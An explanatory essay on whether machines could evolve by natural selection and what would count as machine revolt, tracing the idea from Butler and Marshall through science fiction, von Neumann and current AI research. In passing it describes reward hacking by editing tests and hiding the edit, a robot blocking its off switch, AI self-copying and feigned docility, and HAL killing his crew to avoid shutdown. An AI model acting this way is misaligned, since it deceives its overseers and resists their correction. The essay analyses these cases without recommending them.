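# Robot evolution and machine revolt in fiction, public opinion and AI research

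## What would it take for robots to evolve, and what would count as a revolt?

Robot evolution is the idea that machines could change over generations as living things do, with some variants leaving more copies than others. Machine revolt is the idea that machines could deliberately turn on the people who made or run them. Both ideas are older than the electronic computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise against humanity. Both ideas have since become common in novels and films, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now study them as practical questions.

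Robot evolution and machine revolt are separate claims that need separate tests, though they often appear together. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, once warned that if people programmed advanced AI wrongly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote this warning at the start of *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper that disputes much of the reasoning behind it.

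### The conditions for selection

Charles Darwin described natural selection in terms of a struggle for existence. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stripped the argument down to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring take after their parents in this respect. Offspring presuppose copying of some kind, so the requirements come to four:

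- new individuals come from existing ones (copying);
- individuals differ from one another (variation);
- a new individual resembles the one it came from more than it resembles the rest (inheritance);
- some variants leave more copies than others (unequal success, or differential fitness).

Lists of the conditions for evolution usually have three or four entries, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Writers disagree about how strictly to read "copying". Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that each version need only resemble the one before it, without biological reproduction. On that reading, web browsers evolve too. Chrome spread, rivals imitated it, and Microsoft discontinued Internet Explorer in 2022.

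The list does not include genes or a struggle for survival. Selection can work on new variants whether they appear at random or are biased towards useful forms. Local, short-term advantage drives the process. It involves no foresight or tendency to progress, as Godfrey-Smith points out in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*.

The same chapter sets out the simplest mathematical model, the replicator dynamics. Suppose that a large population holds two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly. Type A makes up a share p of the population, and each A leaves W_A copies on average, against W_B for each B. One generation later the share of A is

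p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

If variant A starts at 1 per cent of a population and leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than variant B, which makes up the rest, A passes half the population after 49 generations. That many generations would take more than a thousand years for human beings and under a minute for a program that copies itself once a second.

Real inheritance is seldom exact, and a more general formula, the Price equation, allows for this. It divides the change in the average value of any trait Z into two parts:

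ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Here W is an individual's number of descendants divided by the population average. The covariance term measures selection, or whether individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The inheritance term, E_W(ΔZ), measures how far descendants differ from the individuals they came from. The two terms can cancel, as in a population of two large individuals of size 2 and two small ones of size 1. If the large pair leaves three offspring, one of them small, and the small pair leaves one small offspring, selection adds 0.25 to the average size and imperfect inheritance subtracts 0.25. The new generation again has two large and two small members. Lewontin's conditions hold here even though the population doesn't change, so they are a good guide to when evolution will happen but don't guarantee it.

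### Natural selection, artificial selection and plain improvement

The four conditions don't specify who or what determines which variants leave copies. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who choose their stock on purpose, which he called methodical selection. He then turned to unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without planning to alter the breed, and then to natural selection, in which nobody chooses. Selection by breeders or engineers is called artificial selection.

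Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral populations by who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people decide which animals breed, and it goes feral when the animals regain that control. House cats fall in between, since most of them pick their own mates. Human control does not make the result harmless, since breeders have produced both meek and vicious dogs, depending on what they wanted. For AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, draw a similar line between human "breeding" and an "ecosystem scenario" of uncontrolled evolution.

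"AI is evolving" can therefore mean that engineers keep and copy the systems they prefer, or that variants are spreading without anyone choosing among them. Very often it means only that newer systems do more than older ones. The Price equation helps distinguish these meanings. When a company replaces a model with a better version redesigned by its engineers, average capability rises through the equation's inheritance term, because somebody changed the descendant from its ancestor. The covariance term may be zero. Anyone who claims that selection is occurring, whether natural or artificial, has to show that variants with more of some trait left more copies.

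### Cars, viruses and chatbots

Car models pass an easy version of the test. They vary, each new model keeps much of its predecessor's design, and some lines sell while others die out. They resemble living species closely enough that the researcher Erik Gjesfjeld could adapt a technique for fossil plants and animals to the birth and death of 3,575 car models, as ASME's *Does Competition Drive Innovation?* describes. But a car does not copy itself. A factory builds it from plans that engineers have altered on purpose, and buyers decide which plans stay in production. The buyers are rather like Darwin's unconscious breeders, since they want a good car and aren't thinking about future models. Designers also borrow freely from rival products, as Boudry and Friederich note, so the family trees of products are more tangled than those of animals, which mostly branch.

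For robots to evolve in the physical world, they would have to reproduce without an engineer designing each new one. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes how. Each robot has a digital specification, the equivalent of DNA. Software evaluates the robots' behaviour and gives those that work well a better chance of becoming parents. It then changes one parent's specification at random, or mixes the specifications of two, and printers and robot arms build the offspring. The digital step is routine, but building the body is hard. In 2021 no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with processor, battery, sensors and motors, so laboratories combined printed parts with ready-made ones. Evolution also requires variation between robots. In 2005 researchers demonstrated robots that could build replicas of themselves, but every replica was identical, so there were no differences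 for selection to act on.

Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and many of them vary. A polymorphic virus encrypts itself differently each time, so every copy is unique (*Correlation of biological and computer viruses through evolutionary game theory*, 2021). *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) points out that the disguised copies all do the same thing, so a defence that recognises the behaviour catches all of them. New functions came from human programmers, who, as far as Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami knew, had written all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs that appeared in 2007. Part of the reason viruses did not evolve new functions themselves is that random changes usually break ordinary machine code. Scientists who study digital evolution instead use programming languages in which at least several per cent of mutations leave a working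 program.

In one exception, random damage to a virus produced a variant that still replicated and that most scanners missed. In another, an error in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of viruses that infected documents. These accidents came close to meeting all four conditions, but the paper found no virus that went on to build up new abilities over successive generations.

Chatbots are harder to place because the answer depends on how companies make them. A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that developers train to predict text. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a vast body of writing. The training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct prediction slightly more likely each time. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice,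 but it is not yet a useful assistant.

The assistant's manner comes from post-training, in which developers train the model further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises. The score used in training is called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to produce answers that score higher. Ordinarily this is not evolution by selection, because training changes a single set of weights and does not need a population of models that leave different numbers of offspring.

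Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools and running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task, and the model writes a command, for instance to search the web or run code. The program carries out the command and returns the result, and the model then writes its next command, continuing over many steps until the task is finished. Besides the model's weights, an agent has standing instructions (the prompt), stored notes (the memory) and a set of tools.

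Successive versions of a commercial chatbot vary, and users and companies favour some over others. Each version also inherits from earlier ones in Hendrycks's loose sense, because engineers reuse data, designs and methods that worked before, even when they train a new model from scratch. But GPT-4, as Boudry and Friederich put it, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. People decided what to build and release, so this is artificial selection mixed with a lot of redesign.

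Models that anyone may download have clearer family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository where developers upload adapted versions of existing models. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, as inheritance requires, but models adapted from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child. Rare random copying errors would not produce that pattern, which is consistent with many developers changing the same things in the same direction, for example towards English-only use. The comparison is limited because the "genes" it measured were the models' catalogue entries and documentation, not their weights or behaviour.

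Agents raise the question again because their notes, prompts and tools can change while they run. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose asking whether each system could "become a lineage". They would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, whether something rewrites them, whether some pressure favours certain variants, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as rented computers. These checks put the four conditions into practical form and add access to outside resources.

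### What would count as a revolt

Machine revolt means deliberate action by machines against the people who made or run them, for ends of the machines' own. A case has to contain three elements:

- an aim of the machine's own;
- knowledge that people oppose it;
- action against those people, such as deceiving them, disabling their controls or injuring them.

The aim is the hardest to establish. In Boudry and Friederich's account, a chess program that people say "wants" to win has a narrow, short-sighted goal and no conception of what it is or how it came about. They would call an AI system selfish in a fuller sense if its own continued existence were among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. This test can be applied without settling whether the system is conscious, because it concerns what the system pursues and what it does when people try to stop it.

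An industrial robot that swings its arm into a worker it failed to detect has caused an accident. It had no aim opposed to the worker's, did not know of any objection, and did not direct the blow against anyone.

A machine that follows a misread or badly framed instruction can look as if it is revolting. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) retells Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a broom fetches water under a spell that the apprentice cannot stop. When he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching water. To someone watching, the broom would seem to be resisting him, but it is still following his order, and nothing in the story suggests that it understands he has changed his mind.

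Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, comes closer to revolt. For example, a coding agent that should repair a program might instead edit the tests so that the faulty program passes. The system is pursuing something its developers did not intend, although they instilled it by rewarding the score. Often there is no sign that the system recognizes that anyone would object, and it edits the tests to get the score rather than to oppose the developers. If the agent also hides the edit because the developers would object, it knows that they would and is deceiving them, but whether the aim is its own remains in doubt.

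The same doubt applies to instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach some other goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Suppose the robot knows its owner wants to switch it off and blocks the switch to finish the errand. It is knowingly defying its owner, but the errand came from the owner. An order that the owner has knowingly withdrawn is probably no longer the owner's aim, and a machine that understands this and carries on has probably made the aim its own, though one could instead call this obedience gone wrong. Readers who require an aim that no human ever supplied will count far fewer cases as revolt.

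### Either could happen without the other

Dogs evolved under human selection and mostly became more obedient. Even natural selection can do great damage without a revolt. The lancet liver fluke, one of Hendrycks's examples, makes an ant climb a blade of grass for a grazing animal to eat, but has no malice towards the ant. The hazards that Eiben and colleagues list for evolving robots include populations that multiply like locusts and use up local resources, and robots that cut up car tyres because their task calls for rubber. They also consider robots so capable that they end up benevolently arranging people's lives. People would lose something in each case, but none of these cases requires a machine that knows people object and acts against them.

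A single system that engineers designed and trained could revolt if it came to hold an aim its operators oppose and acted on it. Unlike evolution, this requires no population or succession of generations. Boudry and Friederich accept that a capable AI might feign docility while it waits, but they would call this Darwinian only if the selfishness had built up gradually over many generations of systems. Čapek's robots also revolt first, and one of the last humans tells them that they "must breed like animals" only later, when they face extinction.

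Evolution could still lead to revolt. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might well resist being switched off if they had competed for survival over many generations, copying themselves beyond human control. Anyone who predicts such a revolt would have to show each step leading to it. An AI system that copies itself onto another computer has met one of the four conditions. Müller and colleagues, who regard evolving AI as an urgent danger, acknowledge that when systems did this in recent experiments, the self-copying was "not yet a consequence of evolution".

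## Who first imagined machines evolving by natural selection?

Alfred Marshall, a young Cambridge mathematician who later became a leading economist, clearly described natural selection among machines in about 1867. The idea is usually credited to Samuel Butler, who published a letter on the subject in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Butler was among the first to argue at length that machines were evolving and might take humanity's place, but in his account people do most of the selecting. Later writers knew Butler's version because Marshall presented his to a small discussion club and it was not published until 1994.

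Taylor and Dorin point out in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) that modern debates about AI seldom look back further than the first digital computers of the 1940s and 1950s. Their book *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020) covers the earlier history, and its chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* discusses Butler, Marshall and the other Victorians.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler emigrated to New Zealand to make money from sheep farming, and he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. In it, Butler looks at machinery the way a naturalist looks at animals.

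He begins by arguing that machines have developed far faster than plants or animals. All machines, he suggests, descend from the lever, and they have since progressed to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day. He therefore proposes a "mechanical kingdom" to follow the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms.

Butler says that in this kingdom "subservience to the use of man" takes the place of natural selection. People keep and copy the machines that serve them and drop the rest. Watches descend from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everybody came to use watches, clocks might go extinct as some reptiles did. Butler also identifies a leftover organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which on early pipes was broad and flat and kept the hot bowl from marking the table. He adds that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because human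 selection acts more promptly than natural selection, though less surely.

This is unconscious artificial selection, as with car buyers. Butler argued that a long series of such purchases could produce a successor to humanity.

Butler thinks the successor would arise because engineers keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will do for machines what intellect has done for human beings. Over the ages, people would become the inferior race. The machines would exceed them in strength and self-control, since they would feel no jealousy, avarice or guilt. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expects the machines to be kind masters who "cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep", because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help produce their young.

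He is inconsistent about this last point. He first says that people will always control the birth of new machines, but a few lines later he allows that machines may eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own, since people have an interest in building them. He notes that machines already help to make other machines, although "a fertile union between two steam engines" seems very remote to him. If it ever happened, the machines would lose one of their reasons for treating people well.

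Butler ends by urging people to declare "war to the death" on machines at once and destroy every one of them. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves humanity is already enslaved. This makes his claim impossible to refute, since he can count both agreement and refusal in its favour.

In Butler's letter, machines gain power over people because more people each day spend their lives tending and improving them. The machines do not revolt, and the only violence is the war that Butler wants people to start against them.

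### The machine chapters of *Erewhon*

Butler returned to England in 1864 and kept rewriting the argument. A London journal published an enlarged version, "The Mechanical Creation", on 1 July 1865. Later that month *The Press* printed another of his articles, "Lucubratio Ebria", which took a very different view. In it Butler described machines as extra limbs that human beings have added to their bodies. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", he wrote, arguing that machines help shape human evolution by changing the surroundings in which people grow up.

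Samuel Butler made the argument most fully in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery some five hundred years earlier, after a learned book persuaded them that machines would supplant humans. The civil war that followed is said to have halved the population. Three chapters give the narrator's translation of the book, much of which consists of answers to objections.

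The first objection is that machines are not conscious. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the three chapters, the Erewhonian author replies that the earth was once a hot ball with no consciousness, and that a mollusc has very little even now. He does not fear any existing machine, but he is alarmed by "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different".

Another objection is that machines cannot reproduce. The author answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble-bee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. People could play the bee's role for machines. The machine that makes a thimble is not itself a thimble, but the author does not think this matters. A complicated machine is "a city or society" whose parts each have their own specialised makers, much as only a few members of an ant colony breed.

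The Erewhonian author would count a car factory, and the people in it, as part of the car's reproductive system. This is a serious reply to the objection that cars cannot evolve because factories build them. It accounts for copying but does not show that selection is outside human control, because people still decide which cars the factory builds.

The author also answers a possible objection, that machines can only evolve into better servants because those that fail to serve people soon die out. He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He says humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost all its machines, the knowledge of how to make more, and all machine-made food. He adds that no individual can safely opt out, because anyone who neglects the best machinery falls behind competitors who use it. Machines cannot struggle with one another, he argues,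 so they have "got man to do their struggling for them".

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, competition between people decides which machines spread, and anyone who tries to stop developing machines loses out to rivals. Butler's 1863 letter did not include this argument. Hendrycks makes a similar one about companies that compete to build AI.

The remedy also changes in the novel, whose fictional author would destroy only the inventions of the previous three hundred years. Butler's letter had offered the comforting idea that machines would be kind masters. The fictional author's opponents now make that argument, and he says that he has nothing in common with them.

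### Did Butler mean it?

Some reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project has published as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he first developed it "for mere fun". He put it into the book to show how easily a writer can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion.

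Samuel Butler told Darwin that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. Samuel Butler had kept this quiet partly because he thought the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he repeated publicly that he had never meant to laugh at Darwin, and hinted at his true target without naming it.

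Butler's reassurance to Darwin may not be the whole truth, since he had an obvious motive for giving it and had spent nine years returning to an idea he now called absurd. Taylor and Dorin report that commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired him, described his technique as mixing the actual and the impossible until the reader cannot tell them apart. Butler does seem to have been serious about machines as limbs. In his preface of 1901, he says that this view led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, a theory he still believed to be "quite sound".

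Butler's disclaimer weakens some parts of his argument more than others. A steam engine burns coal much as an animal digests food, but this resemblance does not show that engines evolve, and Butler was right to warn about misused analogies. The claim that competition forces people to adopt better machines does not depend on such a resemblance, and it could be true whether or not Butler believed it.

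### Other Victorians

The idea of machines that make machines is older than Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler planned a society without work, in which simple machines would produce everything people needed, including more of the same machines. Taylor's *Afterword* (2024) to the history describes how Etzler based his finances on a tenfold increase in machines every year. At that rate one machine would become a million in six years. But Etzler didn't consider variation between the copies, so his machines multiply without evolving.

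Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Darwin, came closer in July 1860. He explained Darwin's theory to readers of *The Atlantic* by asking them to imagine that boats could have offspring. Owners would alter their boats, the offspring would inherit the changes, and people would choose the best sorts for each use. Eventually one original boat would give rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Taylor and Dorin think this may be the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology. Gray called this natural selection, though in his example people do the choosing. He was using boats to explain how animals evolve and made no prediction about machines.

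Marshall's paper "Ye Machine", from about 1867, describes an imaginary machine he designed to find out how much of the human mind a purely mechanical account could explain. The machine contains many wheels. Whenever two wheels turn at the same time, the machine links them with a loose band, and each repetition tightens the band until the movement of one wheel sets off the other. This is a simple form of learning by association. Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, and that the descendants varied slightly by accident. Those that best suited their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. He concluded that natural selection "would thus be in full operation".

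That passage contains copying, variation, inheritance and unequal success, and nobody chooses the winners. Marshall thought natural selection might help such machines develop cooperation and communication, and even sympathy and moral character, and the idea didn't alarm him. The club's active members included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn, but the paper had no audience outside the club for more than a century.

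George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), brought the subject back into print. In the chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race", the narrator predicts machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. The machines first take work from the unskilled and later from the most intellectual people, while human bodies grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" from disuse. Butler believed Eliot had taken the idea from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she may have reached it independently, since she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and knew Darwin personally.

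Unlike the Erewhonian author, who fears that machines may become conscious, Eliot's narrator fears that they never will. Eliot's machines fill the planet with activity as intricate as human speech, but there is "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

### Fiction in which machines compete

Stories about machine evolution became common in the American pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s. Some repeated Butler's ideas. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), robots from another world are amused that people think they are the masters of machines when people do all the work of improving them. In other stories, machines design their own successors instead of evolving by natural selection. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes one of these in detail, S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929). A few later writers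 built whole plots around selection.

In Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), machines change partly by selection and partly by design. Near the end of a long war between East and West, the Western side has built small killing robots called claws. They become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so automatic underground factories are left to produce and improve them. The models vary, and each inherits much from earlier designs. New models look human, among them a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, because soldiers let such figures into their bunkers. Claws with convincing disguises are more successful in the war, but the factories also redesign the claws deliberately. Late in the story, the hero learns that the claws are now competing with one another and that one variety has built a bomb to use against the others.

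Anatoly Dneprov made selection central to *Crabs on the Island*, a story first published in Russian in 1958. Dneprov was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018). In the story, an engineer named Cookling releases a single mechanical crab on a desert island, where it builds copies of itself from metal he spreads around. The copies are not exact, and each crab passes its peculiarities on to the crabs it builds. When loose metal runs short, the crabs attack one another for parts. Cookling expects this struggle to breed an excellent weapon.

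Cookling gets large crabs that are good at finding metal, and one of them kills him for the metal in his false teeth. The crabs' fitness depended on how much metal they could gather, not on the quality Cookling wanted. His death isn't a revolt in the sense defined earlier, because the crab has no grievance against him and does not know that he objects.

In *The Invincible* (1964), Stanisław Lem imagined machines evolving without any engineer. Taylor lists the novel among the most significant stories of its decade about self-reproducing machines. A starship's crew explores a planet where robots from an alien spacecraft have been left to themselves for millions of years. The robots differed in size, intelligence and source of energy, and they built successors modelled on themselves. Energy shortages and war among the machines determined which kinds survived. Larger and cleverer machines died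 out, while the survivors are tiny metal flies, almost mindless when alone, that gather into vast clouds when threatened. The novel gives a good, though fictional, counterexample to the expectation that evolution leads to intelligence.

In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), a scientist concludes that nobody can write a program for a truly intelligent robot, but that such a program could evolve. Robots on the Moon build their own replacements, give them altered versions of their programs, and must compete for parts. The programs vary and are inherited, and competition for parts selects among them. Rucker combines this evolution with revolt, since the robots have also thrown off the rules that made them obey people.

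In James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983), radiation damages an alien factory ship, which then lands on Saturn's moon Titan and starts production with corrupted instructions. Its robots carry different and sometimes incomplete plans, and some can reproduce only by combining their plans with those of another robot. They compete for materials and parts, which determines which designs survive. A million years later, Titan has a mechanical wilderness and a race of intelligent robots who worship the maker they believe they had. These robots threaten nobody, but they are in danger from people on Earth who want to exploit them.

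### From Butler to the computer

Taylor and Dorin note that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, referred to Butler in his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He borrowed this outcome from Butler, but his machines improve by learning and talking to one another, without needing generations of variants.

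The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked on how machines could reproduce, which Butler had left to the imagination. In the late 1940s he showed how a machine could, in principle, make one more complex than itself. Many people had thought it obvious that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes. In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall had argued for divine creation on the ground that no inventor expects a machine to produce one more complex than itself.

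His design has three working parts and a tape:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine that a tape describes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which runs the constructor and then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.

If M is the three parts together and φ(M) is a tape that describes M, the complete parent is M + φ(M). The constructor reads the tape and builds a second M. The copier duplicates the tape, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the second M, making another M + φ(M).

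The machine uses its tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. Without the second use, the tape would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Living cells solve the problem the same way, by both reading and copying their DNA.

The tape also makes evolution possible. Suppose an error changes φ(M) into φ(M + X), where X is an additional device. The parent then builds M + X and gives it the altered tape, so its descendants also have X. If the rest of the machine still works, a simpler machine has produced a more complicated one that can itself reproduce. Damage to the body alone would not be inherited, because the tape would still describe the undamaged machine. Taylor remarks in the *Afterword* that Etzler's moulds could have passed on far less variation, because a mould stores its information in its own shape.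 Von Neumann's design therefore provides copying and heritable variation, but whether some variants are more successful than others depends on where the machines are and what they compete for.

Computer programs can use the same arrangement. In the late 1960s Hamish Dewar of Edinburgh University wrote a program that printed its own text, the first such program as far as Taylor knows. It had a working part and a stored description of itself. Dewar said that biology had not influenced him and that the question had probably come up in the coffee room.

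Fred Stahl, a mathematics student in Detroit, had tried to add competition in 1960. He had read about von Neumann's work in *Scientific American* at 16. Stahl wrote a small "universe" of 1,350 ten-digit memory cells, joined in a ring, for an IBM 650 computer. His program crawled around the ring and "ate" by passing over filled cells. Once it had eaten as many cells as its own length, it wrote a copy of itself behind it. An unreliable copying instruction introduced mutations.

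The first program produced a second, which ate the parent's next offspring before it was complete and later fatally damaged the parent. The survivor was a mutant that moved and ate but never reproduced. Stahl blamed this on the small memory, the slow computer and a badly chosen mutation rate. Still, the experiment had all four ingredients in a real machine, at least briefly. The only known earlier work is Nils Aall Barricelli's from the 1950s, which used simpler patterns of numbers.

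### Who feared succession, and who welcomed it

Eliot's narrator, the Erewhonian author and Wright all dread the replacement of humanity. Wright's "Automata" ends in human extinction and suggests that only a war disastrous enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented it. Winston Churchill, who mentioned Čapek's *R.U.R.* in a 1931 essay on the coming decades, thought science might destroy what makes life worthwhile unless mercy and love grew along with it.

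John W. Campbell, later an influential science fiction editor, took a more hopeful view in "The Last Evolution" (1932). In the story, people and machines live together peacefully until invaders from another solar system wipe out the human race. The machines survive, having designed ever better successors to fight back. One of the last two people takes comfort in the thought that "the machines will go on". Campbell was less confident in "The Machine" (1935), in which a thinking machine provides for every need of a humanlike race, sees them degenerate as a result, and leaves the planet so that they can learn to look after themselves.

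In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people living in hollow globes in space. The globes would build more globes, develop in different ways, and compete for sunlight and material from asteroids. Their inhabitants would gradually replace parts of their bodies with machinery. Bernal welcomed this change. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote, and he thought mechanical man would carry evolution further. But he wanted to prevent artificial life from replacing people, and expected them to use it as an aid and let it evolve freely only in experiments. Taylor and Dorin place him nearer to Butler's idea of machines as limbs than to his warning about a rival race.

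The roboticist Hans Moravec dropped Bernal's restriction. In *Mind Children* (1988), he describes future machines as humanity's offspring, which will inherit its culture, outgrow it and carry on when biological people have faded away. He also proposes transferring human minds into machines so that some people could go with them. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin were more neutral when they wrote about artificial life in 1991. They predicted that organisms designed largely by humans would probably be reproducing and evolving within a century. They called this probably the most significant event "since the emergence of human beings", in a passage that opens *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the first chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book.

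Eliot had already suggested that machines might inherit human knowledge and skill without having any experiences at all. This is a difficulty for anyone who welcomes such heirs, because parents can take comfort in children who enjoy their lives. Natural selection favours whatever gets copied, so it would not ensure that machines had experiences or kept the values their makers cared about. Moravec's comparison with children works only if something else preserves experience and those values.

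The historian George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which follows the idea from the seventeenth century through Butler, von Neumann and Barricelli to the internet. Dyson said he was on the side of nature, but suspected that nature was on the side of the machines. He did not call for war on the machines or celebrate their victory.

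## Why do machines revolt in popular fiction?

Machines in popular fiction usually revolt for one of four reasons. In the best-known examples, people exploit the labour of the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, give conflicting orders to the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, try to switch off the defence network Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and give the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* a duty that it carries out by taking control. Engineers design all of these machines, so their revolts do not depend on competition between variants, which drives stories such as *Second Variety*. Only Čapek's robots clearly have a goal that no human gave them.

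### Exploited labour: *R.U.R.*

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the robots are made of artificial flesh. A factory on a remote island mixes the ingredients in a kneading trough, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves in a mill. Old Rossum, the scientist who discovered the living material, wanted to make real people to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted a product, so he left out everything that does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano, because the best worker from a practical point of view is the cheapest. When the play opens, a robot costs 150 dollars and does the work of two and a half men. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords.

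Helena Glory visits the factory on behalf of a league that wants to free the robots. When she mentions that her town council "engaged" some as street-sweepers, the manager, Domin, corrects her, saying the council bought them. His colleagues tell her that robots want nothing, so they would have no use for wages. Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and destroy the robot as defective. Helena suspects it is a kind of revolt.

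Ten years later Helena has married Domin. Workers in America have smashed robots, and people have given the robots guns to fight them. Governments have bought robots as soldiers and used them in many wars. People have stopped having children. Helena has also persuaded the factory's Dr Gall to make a few hundred robots more like people, hoping that they would understand people and not hate them. One of these, Radius, refuses to work for anyone who only gives orders. He tells her, "I want to be master over people." Soon a robot organisation issues a leaflet telling robots everywhere to kill all human beings, spare the factories and railways, and then return to work.

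While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about who is to blame. Gall blames his own changes to the robots. Busman, who keeps the accounts, answers that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and blames the number of robots that customers demanded. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone who made robots for profit or progress. Čapek doesn't choose between these explanations, which are compatible. Gall's changes gave the robots leaders with a grievance, governments had taught them to fight, and customers had bought enough of them for the revolt to succeed.

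Čapek uses the revolt to test an ideal he takes seriously. Domin acts out of hatred for poverty and drudgery, not greed, and he wanted to turn all of humanity into an aristocracy served by "millions of mechanical slaves". Even under siege he does not regret it. The robots do no better with their freedom, because they have learned from their masters what it means to be human. "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings," Radius tells Alquist after the victory, and he advises him to read history. By then the robots run nine million spindles day and night and have no room left for what they produce.

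### Conflicting orders: HAL

HAL 9000 is the computer aboard the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001*, Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film, which Arthur C. Clarke turned into a novel the same year. HAL reports a fault in a part that proves to be sound. The two astronauts on duty, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, then discuss disconnecting him. HAL kills Poole during a spacewalk and kills three crew members in hibernation, but Bowman survives and shuts him down.

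In Clarke's novel, HAL's revolt stems from an order to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole, although he was made to give accurate information. The order comes from the people in charge of the mission, and the strain of following it leads him into errors, according to the LitCharts study guide to *2001*. He might still have coped if the astronauts had not threatened to disconnect him, which to HAL means death. Killing them would prevent this and, as the magazine Reactor points out, would also mean he no longer had to worry about lying to them.

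Kubrick explained HAL's breakdown differently in an interview with Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar*, saying that HAL went through "an acute emotional crisis" when faced with proof that he could make mistakes. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* points out that the conflict of orders appears in early drafts of the script and in the sequel, *2010*. In the finished film, a recorded briefing that plays after HAL is disconnected reveals that he alone on board had known the purpose of the voyage. No character connects this with the killings, so audiences can accept either explanation.

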